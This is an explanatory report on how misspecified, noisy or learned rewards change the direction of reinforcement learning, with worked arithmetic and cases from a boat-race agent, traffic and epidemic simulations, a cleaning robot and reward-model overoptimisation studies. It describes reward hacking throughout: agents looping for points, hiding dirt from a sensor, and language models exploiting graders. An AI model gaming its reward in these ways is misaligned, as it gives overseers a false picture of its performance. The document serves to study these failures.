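# How a wrong or noisy reward changes the direction of reinforcement learning

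## What a reward does in training, and how it can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries something and receives a score, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs and simulated robots, and it is now a standard stage in building language models such as those behind ChatGPT.

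The training program uses only the reward and has no representation of what the designers intended, so if the wrong behaviour gets a high reward, it becomes more common. In documented cases, from a boat-racing program in 2016 to language models in 2025 and 2026, wrong rewards had different effects. Some systems ended up doing something nobody wanted, while others still learned the intended task, but more slowly. The arithmetic of a single training update explains the difference.

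### From a reward to a change in the model

Researchers call the system being trained the *policy*. For a language model, the policy gives each possible answer to a question a probability, and training changes these probabilities. If an answer has a probability of 0.2, a hundred attempts at the question will produce it about twenty times.

The effect of a reward depends on what other answers to the same question earn. If they all earn 1, there is no reason to make any of them more common. The usual methods therefore use the *advantage*, which is an answer's reward minus the average reward of the policy's answers to that question. If the average is 0.2, an answer that earns 1 has an advantage of 0.8 and an answer that earns 0 has an advantage of −0.2.

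*Policy gradient* methods raise the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lower that of the others. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* boils the family down to one line, which with the advantage as the score reads

Δθ ∝ A × ∇ log π(answer)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and π(answer) is the probability that the policy gives the answer. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely. The advantage A sets how far to move them, and a negative A moves them the opposite way, making the answer less likely. The reward enters the update only through A, so a mistake in the reward can change the size of the move or, far more seriously, reverse its direction.

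Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, predicts the average reward with a second network, usually about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model for mathematics, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses less computation because it needs no second network. The policy answers the same question several times (64 in that paper), and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. GRPO subtracts this baseline from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. If 16 of 64 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. In the basic version, every word of an answer receives the same advantage,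 including the bad steps in a good answer.

Because each answer's score is compared with the group average, some wrong rewards are harmless. If a grader gives every answer the same undeserved bonus, the average rises by the same amount as each score, so the advantages don't change.

Many training recipes add a brake, the *KL penalty*. The letters stand for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The trainers keep a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start and charge the policy for moving away from it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the plain reward r with

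R = r − β log(π / ρ)

where π is the probability the policy now gives the answer, ρ is the probability the frozen copy gives it, and β is the strength of the charge. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was loses about 0.23 of its reward. The penalty kept the text coherent, and it also kept the policy close to the kind of text on which the scoring was still reliable. It has since gone somewhat out of fashion. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 course lecture, lists recent recipes that leave it out, among them those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi, and reports a trade-off from one project of his own team, in which a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

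### Why the reward is a stand-in

The *true reward* is the score that would express exactly what the designers want. It is almost never available in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that qualities such as truthfulness are hard to define with a simple program. So designers train on a *proxy reward*, a score they can compute.

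The simplest proxy is a hand-written formula, such as the points in a game or the number of words a summary shares with a reference summary. Such formulas are cheap to run and can score any number of outputs, but for many language tasks they miss most of what makes a text good, so Ziegler and colleagues used human judgement instead.

People, however, cannot judge fast enough to score every attempt. A training run in that study involved two million attempts, while the largest set of human comparisons held about 60,000. The researchers therefore trained a neural network, called a *reward model*, on the human comparisons to predict which of several texts a person would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward for all two million attempts. The human judgements were also inconsistent. When the researchers compared their choices among four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, against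 25% for guessing.

Problems in mathematics and programming often have a right answer, and a *grader* can check responses against it. The grader, which many papers call a verifier, may be a short program or another language model. It can make a *false negative*, rejecting a right answer, or a *false positive*, rewarding a wrong one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives examples of both. A program that compares answers character by character may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Tests for computer code tend instead to accept wrong programs. Even a grader that makes neither error usually checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

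Companies can also base the reward on feedback from their users. Besides explicit ratings, they can use less direct signals, and Lambert mentions asking for a new answer, closing the tab and writing an angry message. All of these indicate whether someone liked an answer at the time, which is related to whether the answer was good but isn't the same thing.

*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy earns a high proxy reward in a way that fails to raise the true reward or lowers it. It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward may also earn a very high proxy reward on new questions, because it has learned to do well on the proxy rather than on the true reward.

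### One question, three answers

A small invented example shows how these mistakes enter the update. A model can give three answers to a maths question: the correct answer, with probability 0.2; a plain wrong answer, with probability 0.7; and a wrong answer containing the phrase "it is easy to check", with probability 0.1. A correct answer should earn a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0.

On average, the push that training gives an answer's raw score equals the answer's probability times its advantage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) derives this for a simplified policy in which each answer has its own raw score and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The textbook update rule in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh gives the same result when averaged over the answers the model might give. A rare answer therefore gets only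 a small push, even if its reward is very wrong.

| Grader | Correct answer | Plain wrong answer | Wrong answer with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | +0.16 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Flips 20% of grades at random | +0.096 | −0.084 | −0.012 |
| Always rewards the phrase | +0.14 | −0.21 | +0.07 |
| Reversed | −0.16 | +0.14 | +0.02 |

If the grader makes no mistakes, a fifth of the answers earn a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.2. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.8, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.2. Multiplying these advantages by the probabilities gives the first row.

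If the grader flips each grade with probability 0.2, regardless of the answer, a correct answer receives 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, with or without the phrase. The average reward rises to 0.32 and the advantages shrink to 0.48 and −0.12. Every push keeps its sign but shrinks to 0.6 of its former size (1 minus the two error rates of 0.2). *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of mistake, *random error*, as one that is independent of the question and the answer once we know whether the answer is right.

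Suppose instead that the grader's only mistake is to reward any answer containing the phrase. The average reward is then 0.3, and the two rewarded answers both have an advantage of 0.7. The push on the phrase changes from −0.02 to +0.07, so training now reinforces a wrong answer. Egashira and colleagues call this kind of mistake a *systematic error*, one that depends on some property of the question or answer, such as a keyword or format. The push on the correct answer falls only slightly, from 0.16 to 0.14, so an engineer who watched only the model's accuracy would see it rise and might not notice the error.

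The random grader gets 20% of the answers wrong, while the grader that favors the phrase gets 10% wrong, because a tenth of the answers contain it. Yet only the second grader changes the direction of a push. Gupta and Joshi also conclude from the studies they survey that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

The last row shows a *reversed* reward, which gives 1 to the wrong answers and 0 to the right one. A misplaced minus sign in the training code would have the same effect. The average reward is 0.8 and every advantage changes sign, so the update is as large as it would be with the correct reward but in the opposite direction.

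In a real language model, answers share the same weights, so a push on one answer also moves similar answers. The full equation in Shang and colleagues has an extra term for each of these side effects, but the push an answer receives from its own reward still has the form used here.

### Why repetition matters

Each of these pushes has only a small effect by itself. Suppose the training program multiplies each push by a step size of 0.01 before adding it to the raw score. With the grader that always rewards the phrase, one update raises the phrase's probability from 10% to about 10.02%.

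After 500 updates, with the pushes recalculated after each one, the error-free grader brings the correct answer from 20% to about 62% and leaves the phrase at about 9%. The phrase-rewarding grader brings the correct answer to about 56% and the phrase to about 17%. The reversed reward lowers the correct answer to about 8%. With random flips, the correct answer reaches 42%, the same level the error-free grader reaches after 300 updates, so the noise slows learning but more training makes up for it.

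A grader's error rate can also change during training. At the start, the phrase-rewarding grader accepts 12.5% of the wrong answers. After 500 updates it accepts about 39% of them, even though the grader is unchanged, because more of the wrong answers now contain the phrase. The random grader accepts 20% of wrong answers both at the start and at the end. As Egashira and colleagues stress, a policy that changes how it answers can make systematic errors more or less frequent, but it has no such control over random ones. Engineers who measure an error rate before training may therefore learn little about what the rate will be later.

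In practice, the training program estimates the average push from the answers it samples, so a single wrong grade can move the model the wrong way for one update. If the errors are random, the next one will probably fall on some other answer, and over many updates the errors largely cancel. But a grader that rewards a phrase makes the same mistake each time the phrase appears. Lambert puts the length of a typical run at thousands or even millions of batches, with an update after each batch, so even a slight push in a constant direction has time to add up.

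## Hand-written scores in a boat race and a traffic simulation

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course, and most people think the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other players. The score rises when a boat hits a target along the route, but progress around the course doesn't directly earn points. When OpenAI trained an agent on the game in 2016, its researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

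OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

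The game never miscounted a target, so the score had no random error. An attempt with more circling than usual has a positive advantage, so training makes circling more common. Once the agent circles most of the time, its average score is higher than the score for an ordinary finish, so an attempt that finishes the race has a negative advantage and training makes finishing rarer.

Clark and Amodei suggest remedies but report no test of them on the boat. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could rate its attempts, and a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. An agent could also infer a common-sense reward from many similar games, but that inference can be wrong too. If those games barely penalize driving off the road, the agent may treat it as harmless in a setting where it isn't.

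*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a boat race small enough to work out by hand. The agent sees a reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers want. The track is a ring of eight squares around a wall, and four of the squares have arrows pointing clockwise. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) lists the rewards. Each step subtracts 1, and entering an arrow square in the direction of the arrow adds 3. A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so its total reward is 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. An agent can also get 4 in eight steps by moving on and off a single arrow square, entering it four times. The hidden score rises with each clockwise move and falls with each move back, so it ends at zero for the second agent.

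In CoastRunners, looping earned more reward than racing. Here the two earn the same, and that is enough to make the reward faulty, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer laps. Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning agents on all their environments. With some tuning, both learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the visible reward.

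Language models can fall into the same loop. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave several models a text version of the boat race without telling them the goal or the scoring. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off one arrow, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. But GPT-5-mini also earned less visible reward, averaging 9.4 to Qwen's 24.1, out of about 25 for a perfect 50-step run. Its loop may therefore be clumsy play more than a successful exploit. The paper's training experiments are more relevant to this report's question. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward in these environments, that reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models' early competence, which led the models to settle on a strategy with a good enough reward before trying a better one.

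### Why designers pay for progress

If OpenAI had rewarded the boat only for finishing, nearly all its early attempts would have earned 0 and given training nothing to reinforce, because a boat that steers at random almost never finishes. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress toward the goal, which is called *reward shaping*.

Randløv and Alstrøm had run into this problem eighteen years before the boat race, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Their agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned rewards on the part of each circle where it approached the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

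Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state of the task a number Φ, called its *potential*, which might for example be higher nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Ng and colleagues proved that with such a bonus the best policy stays the best, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

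Adding up the bonuses around a closed loop shows why circling no longer pays. Suppose there is no discount (γ = 1) and the agent goes from A to B to C and back to A. Its bonuses are

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potentials are 0, 3 and 6, the agent gains 3 twice and then loses 6 when it returns to the start.

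The same cancellation happens between neighbouring steps when rewards are discounted. After n moves, the discounted bonuses add up to γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving only −Φ(first state). That amount depends only on where the agent started, so, like a bonus that every answer receives, it doesn't change which policy is best.

A fixed bonus for each step in the right direction, with no matching penalty for stepping back, can reward an agent for going back and forth. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, gives an example in which each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100 and a move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then total 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Without a discount, an agent that repeats this long enough collects more reward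 than it would by reaching the goal. If the step back also subtracts 3, as the theorem requires, the round trip totals −2 and the agent does better to head for the goal.

The lagoon in CoastRunners was like the one-sided bonus, because the boat gained points for hitting three targets on every circle and never lost them. A designer who wanted to keep rewarding targets could make the potential depend on how many different targets the boat has passed in the proper order, so that hitting the same target again would not raise it. Ng and colleagues tested a similar potential in a grid where an agent had to collect four flags in order. The state recorded how many flags the agent already had, and the potential rose with that number.

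The proof works because the bonus lowers the total future reward of every action available in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that these bonuses produce the same updates as giving the agent different initial estimates of what each action is worth. They influence where the agent explores first but don't make the detour worth anything.

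Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other kind of change to the reward may give a worse policy the highest total reward unless the designer knows more about the environment. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular task, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Treating a means as an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a very small misplaced bonus can do damage. They distinguish a state's *reward*, which is what the designers want for its own sake, from its *value*, which is the future reward an ideal policy can expect from there, relative to that policy's long-run average. The top of a ladder may have a high value because it leads to a prize, even if standing there earns no reward.

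A proxy *conflates* reward and value if it is a blend of the two:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

Here β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. The full definition also lets the designer multiply the proxy by a positive constant or add a constant to it, since neither changes which policy is best.

The example has three states. The first is a waiting state, where the agent usually stays for a long time because each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. Leaving takes it to the second state, the means, which has a reward of −1. There the agent can stay or move on to the third state, the end, which has a large reward M. From the end it returns to the waiting state.

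Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the waiting state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 a step. An agent that stays at the means earns −1 a step, the worst possible result. With the waiting state's value set to zero, a proxy with only 3% conflation looks like this:

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy with β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
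| Waiting state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| End | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The proxy reward for the end is still about fifty times the proxy reward for the means. But the agent can reach the end only once in 102 steps, so going round the cycle earns a proxy reward of about 1.0 a step, while staying at the means earns 1.9. The policy with the highest proxy reward therefore stays at the means forever, and its true reward is −1 a step. With these numbers, the best policy under the proxy switches between these two behaviours at a β of about 0.02.

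Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the degree of conflation β is, a large enough M and a small enough ε will make the worst policy in this example score highest. The theorem covers only the three-state example. The researchers expect the same problem in other environments where the agent can seldom revisit high-reward states but can often visit states with high value and little reward. A boat race fits that description, because the boat finishes once while the targets keep reappearing. Marklund and colleagues also concede that real proxies will rarely be an exact blend of reward and value.

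Rewarding an agent for a state's value does harm when the agent collects that reward again on each visit. Klassen points out that the same value makes an excellent potential Φ, and would make the task easy to learn. With value as the potential, the agent gains reward only when it moves to a better state and loses reward when it moves to a worse one. It gets nothing for staying in a state that is only a means to the goal.

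Such a bonus can also arise when a network learns its reward from human choices. A person who dislikes vegetables may still choose them over ice cream to be healthy, and a network that learns from such choices can reward eating vegetables for its own sake.

### Nine wrong rewards in four simulations

The boat and the bicycle are single cases that researchers found by accident. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first systematic study, and its rewards were wrong on purpose. It used four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in road traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, the researchers wrote a true reward and one or more proxies, nine proxies in all. They trained agents on the proxies and used the true reward only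 to judge the outcome.

Each proxy was wrong in one of three ways. A *misweighted* proxy includes the right considerations but gives one of them too little weight. An *ontological* error measures the goal in a different way, such as by average speed instead of average travel time. An error of *scope* measures the right thing over too small an area. The table shows how the true reward changed, in most cases as Pan and colleagues enlarged the neural networks.

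| Task | What was wrong with the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of travel time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
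| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of points | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In the traffic task with the average-speed proxy, cars from an on-ramp had to merge onto a highway. The policy controlled a few of the cars, and simulated human drivers controlled the rest. The designers wanted short journeys, and a higher average speed seems like nearly the same goal. Policies with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

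Average speed can rise even as average travel time gets worse. In a made-up example, eleven cars each have a kilometre to drive. If the last car merges, all of them drive at 15 metres per second and arrive after 67 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other ten drive at 20 metres per second and arrive after 50 seconds, which raises the average speed of all eleven to about 18 metres per second. But after ten minutes the last car is still waiting, and the average travel time has already reached 100 seconds.

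The epidemic agent's behavior was less obviously perverse. Its proxy counted health and the economy but left out the political damage from restrictions. Larger networks tightened the rules before intensive-care units showed signs of trouble, which kept both illness and average restrictions low. This policy scored very well on the proxy but lowered the true reward, because Pan and colleagues had included a penalty for imposing rules on a public that could see no reason for them. In the diabetes task, the larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin, and at American prices the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. How bad these two outcomes are depends on how far one accepts the researchers' choice of true rewards.

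The largest networks were between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest, depending on the task. With the harmful proxies, larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size, where the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. A designer who tested only the smaller traffic policies would have seen cars merging properly and had little warning that a larger policy would stop a car.

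Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in ways other than enlarging their networks. When the Riverraid agent's proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true one. A larger network had done no harm with that same proxy, so the "No" in the table applies only to network size. In the traffic task, they varied how finely the agent could control acceleration by rounding its commands to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing for infections, which gave the epidemic agent better information, lowered its true reward slightly.

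Four of the nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew. One of these rewarded a Riverraid agent for surviving without shooting and ignored the game's points. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also raised the true reward because the plane scored points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation ran on, which gave them a high reward for surviving.

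Pan and colleagues measured how well the harmful proxies tracked the true reward in four cases. They compared the two rewards over 30 runs of each policy, once very early in training and once when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was positive in every case except the merging task with average speed. It was lower late in training than at the start, but still high. So a designer can find before training that a proxy closely tracks the true reward and still end up with a policy that does badly.

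They also tried to detect the harmful policies by comparing each one with a trusted policy that people had checked. The detectors measured how differently the two policies would act in the same situations. Each detector did poorly on at least one task. The one that averaged a standard measure of this difference over time scored 52.7% on the merging task with average speed, where guessing would score 50%.

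*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a possible reason. It reuses the traffic, epidemic and diabetes tasks and argues that designers should compare the situations that policies bring about as well as their individual actions. It is normal for a car on a ramp to stop for a moment, but strange for it to wait a long time. The usual KL penalty depends only on the actions. In these experiments, a penalty based on how often the policy visits each situation was better at keeping the true reward from falling.

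### When the reward leaves something out

The epidemic proxy left out political cost, and the traffic proxy left out how long a stopped passenger had to wait. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when such an omission is bound to be harmful. In their model, people care about several features of the world and want more of each, but the proxy covers only some of them.

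The crucial assumption is that all the features draw on the same limited resources. Once those run out, the system can get more of one feature only by giving up some of another. It gains nothing by preserving a feature that the proxy omits, so as long as any of that feature is left, the system can trade a little more of it for something the proxy counts. So if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible level, which is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem.

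One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true reward is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the proxy reward includes only those two.

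Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below 0. The squares add up to 100 and the true reward is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the true reward at first rises, reaching 20, the most the limit allows, when all four features are 5. The proxy is then only 10 and can still rise to its maximum of about 14.1, where revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are 0. The true reward is then also about 14.1, lower than at the start.

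Because the true reward improved at first, designers who measured it only early in training would conclude that the proxy worked. The true reward also rose and then fell for the Riverraid agent with too little weight on smooth movement.

In this example the loss is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers omitted features that can fall much further. It requires, roughly, that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This condition is met, for instance, when each feature brings diminishing benefit for the resources it takes and some further technical conditions hold. Optimising a fixed proxy that omits a feature will then eventually bring the true reward below any given level, provided the omitted feature can fall low enough. This is true whichever features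 the designers include and whichever optimisation method they use.

The result assumes that optimisation continues without limit, whereas real training runs stop. It also assumes that raising the proxy eventually lowers the omitted feature. The Riverraid plane that had to survive without shooting scored more points the longer it survived, so the omitted feature rose along with the proxy. When a designer leaves a feature out of the reward, it therefore helps to check whether the policy can get more reward by reducing that feature. The boat in CoastRunners could, because staying in the lagoon took time away from the course.

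Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the loss. First, the system can hold every omitted feature at its current level, so that it can raise the proxy only by raising the true reward. This is hard to do when nobody has listed those features. Second, the designers can replace the proxy at regular intervals with one based on the features that currently matter most. This works if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted features. In the recommender example, designers who revised the proxy when all four features were at 5 could keep the early gain and avoid the later loss.

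### A robot that covers the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment on penalizing an agent for specific exploits. A simulated cleaning robot worked in a grid of 25 squares with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The true objective was to put the dirt in the bin, and the robot could carry one piece at a time. It could also cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward came from a sensor that counted squares with no visible dirt, so it rewarded covering dirt as much as picking it up.

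Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered every piece of dirt it stood on and delivered none to the bin. The other delivered an average of 3.6 pieces. Their final sensor readings were almost the same, 24.0 and 23.9. As in the small boat race, the proxy did not favour the intended behaviour, and here the unintended behaviour took less work.

After 500 practice runs, an agent that learned only from the proxy covered two pieces of dirt in its final test and delivered none. Osei identifies a second exploit, picking dirt up and never delivering it, which works because the sensor registers a square as clean as soon as the dirt is off the floor. The paper describes the agent as discovering both exploits without guidance, although the final test totals show only covering.

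The training reward also included a potential-based bonus that guided the agent towards the nearest dirt and, when it was carrying some, towards the bin. This didn't prevent the exploit, and the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't imply that it would. According to the theorem, adding such a bonus doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward. If the original reward encourages covering dirt, the bonus doesn't reduce that incentive.

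Osei then subtracted 2 from the training reward each time the agent covered dirt, and again if it was still carrying dirt when the run ended. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, with the same final sensor reading as before. The penalty had a precise justification. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or carried off without delivery, so in each run

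proxy gain = deliveries + penalised events

If a designer stopped each run after a fixed number of penalised events, the true reward could fall short of the proxy gain by at most that number. Osei derived this guarantee but did not train an agent with such a limit.

The improvement is real, but the penalty doesn't explain all of it. Half of each training batch for the new agent came from recorded runs of an honest policy, because random exploration rarely led to a delivery. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote these recordings, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the first agent. The exploits also did not both disappear completely, although the paper states that they did. The new agent's proxy gain was 3 and it made two deliveries without covering anything, so it must have picked up a third piece and never delivered it.

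All the training used a single layout. The sum works only because just three things can happen to each piece of dirt, and Osei could list them in advance. To write a similar penalty for CoastRunners, someone would have had to foresee that the boat could keep scoring in the lagoon.

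## Reward models trained on human preferences

Osei listed in advance every way the cleaning robot might earn an undeserved reward, but nobody can do this for written answers. Errors in a reward model are also harder to find than errors in a formula written by hand, because the model learns its scores from people's choices.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score. They then collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a prediction of the person's choice:

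P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the formula predicts that people will pick A 73% of the time. When a person picks A, training raises A's score relative to B's in proportion to 0.27, the probability the formula gave to B. When a person picks B, training raises B's score relative to A's in proportion to 0.73, so the less likely choice changes the reward model more.

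Only the difference between scores matters here, and a comparison records which answer a person preferred but not by how much. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) point out that a reward model can fit its comparisons perfectly and still score an answer far too high or too low.

The comparisons also cover only some kinds of answer, typically those a model wrote before reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. A policy can then keep increasing its reward by writing answers far longer than any in the comparisons, even after the extra length stops helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward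 model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates, because an answer can score highest either by being good or by being overrated. As the policy changes, more of its answers differ from those in the comparisons, so the reward model has more chances to overrate them. This is one reason a reward model's accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to its value in training, as Shang and colleagues also argue.

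### A large model in place of the human

Finding out when a policy starts to get worse takes far more human judgements than researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model from the company's InstructGPT project, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on nine-tenths of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, against the proxies and used the gold model to measure the result.

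They optimised in two ways, reinforcement learning with PPO and *best-of-n*. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score.

One of the prompts Gao and colleagues used was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, a small proxy model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Out of a hundred, the proxy's top choice was an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top choice was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment measures only how far the proxies depart from it. They acknowledge that the difference between a reward model's training labels and what people want is a further source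 of error.

When the scores were averaged over many prompts, the pattern was much smoother. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call this decline *overoptimisation*. Larger reward models and more data both led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

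A policy of 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model more than the usual one of 1.2 billion. The larger policy started with better answers and had less to gain, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result differs from the traffic simulation, where larger networks found a harmful strategy that smaller ones missed.

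### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by its KL distance from the starting model. For best-of-n, this distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives about 5.9. They wrote their curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL distance, and set the starting model's gold score to 0:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

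In both, α mainly sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly the decline sets in. The researchers fitted the two numbers separately for each method. (This β has nothing to do with the ones in earlier sections.)

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

d = α / 2β

and the gold score there is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

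d = e^(α/β − 1)

where the gold score is βd.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.4 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The peak is then at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL distance of about 20. The table also shows a better reward model with β = 0.3. In the reinforcement learning experiments, α hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while β fell as the reward model grew.

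| KL distance | Gold score, β = 0.4 | Gold score, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 49 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 148 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

A policy trained with the first reward model is no better at a distance of 148 than when it started, while one trained with the second is still close to its peak, which it reaches at a distance of about 106. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training. But the two policies score the same at a distance of 1, so measuring early would not show a difference between the reward models.

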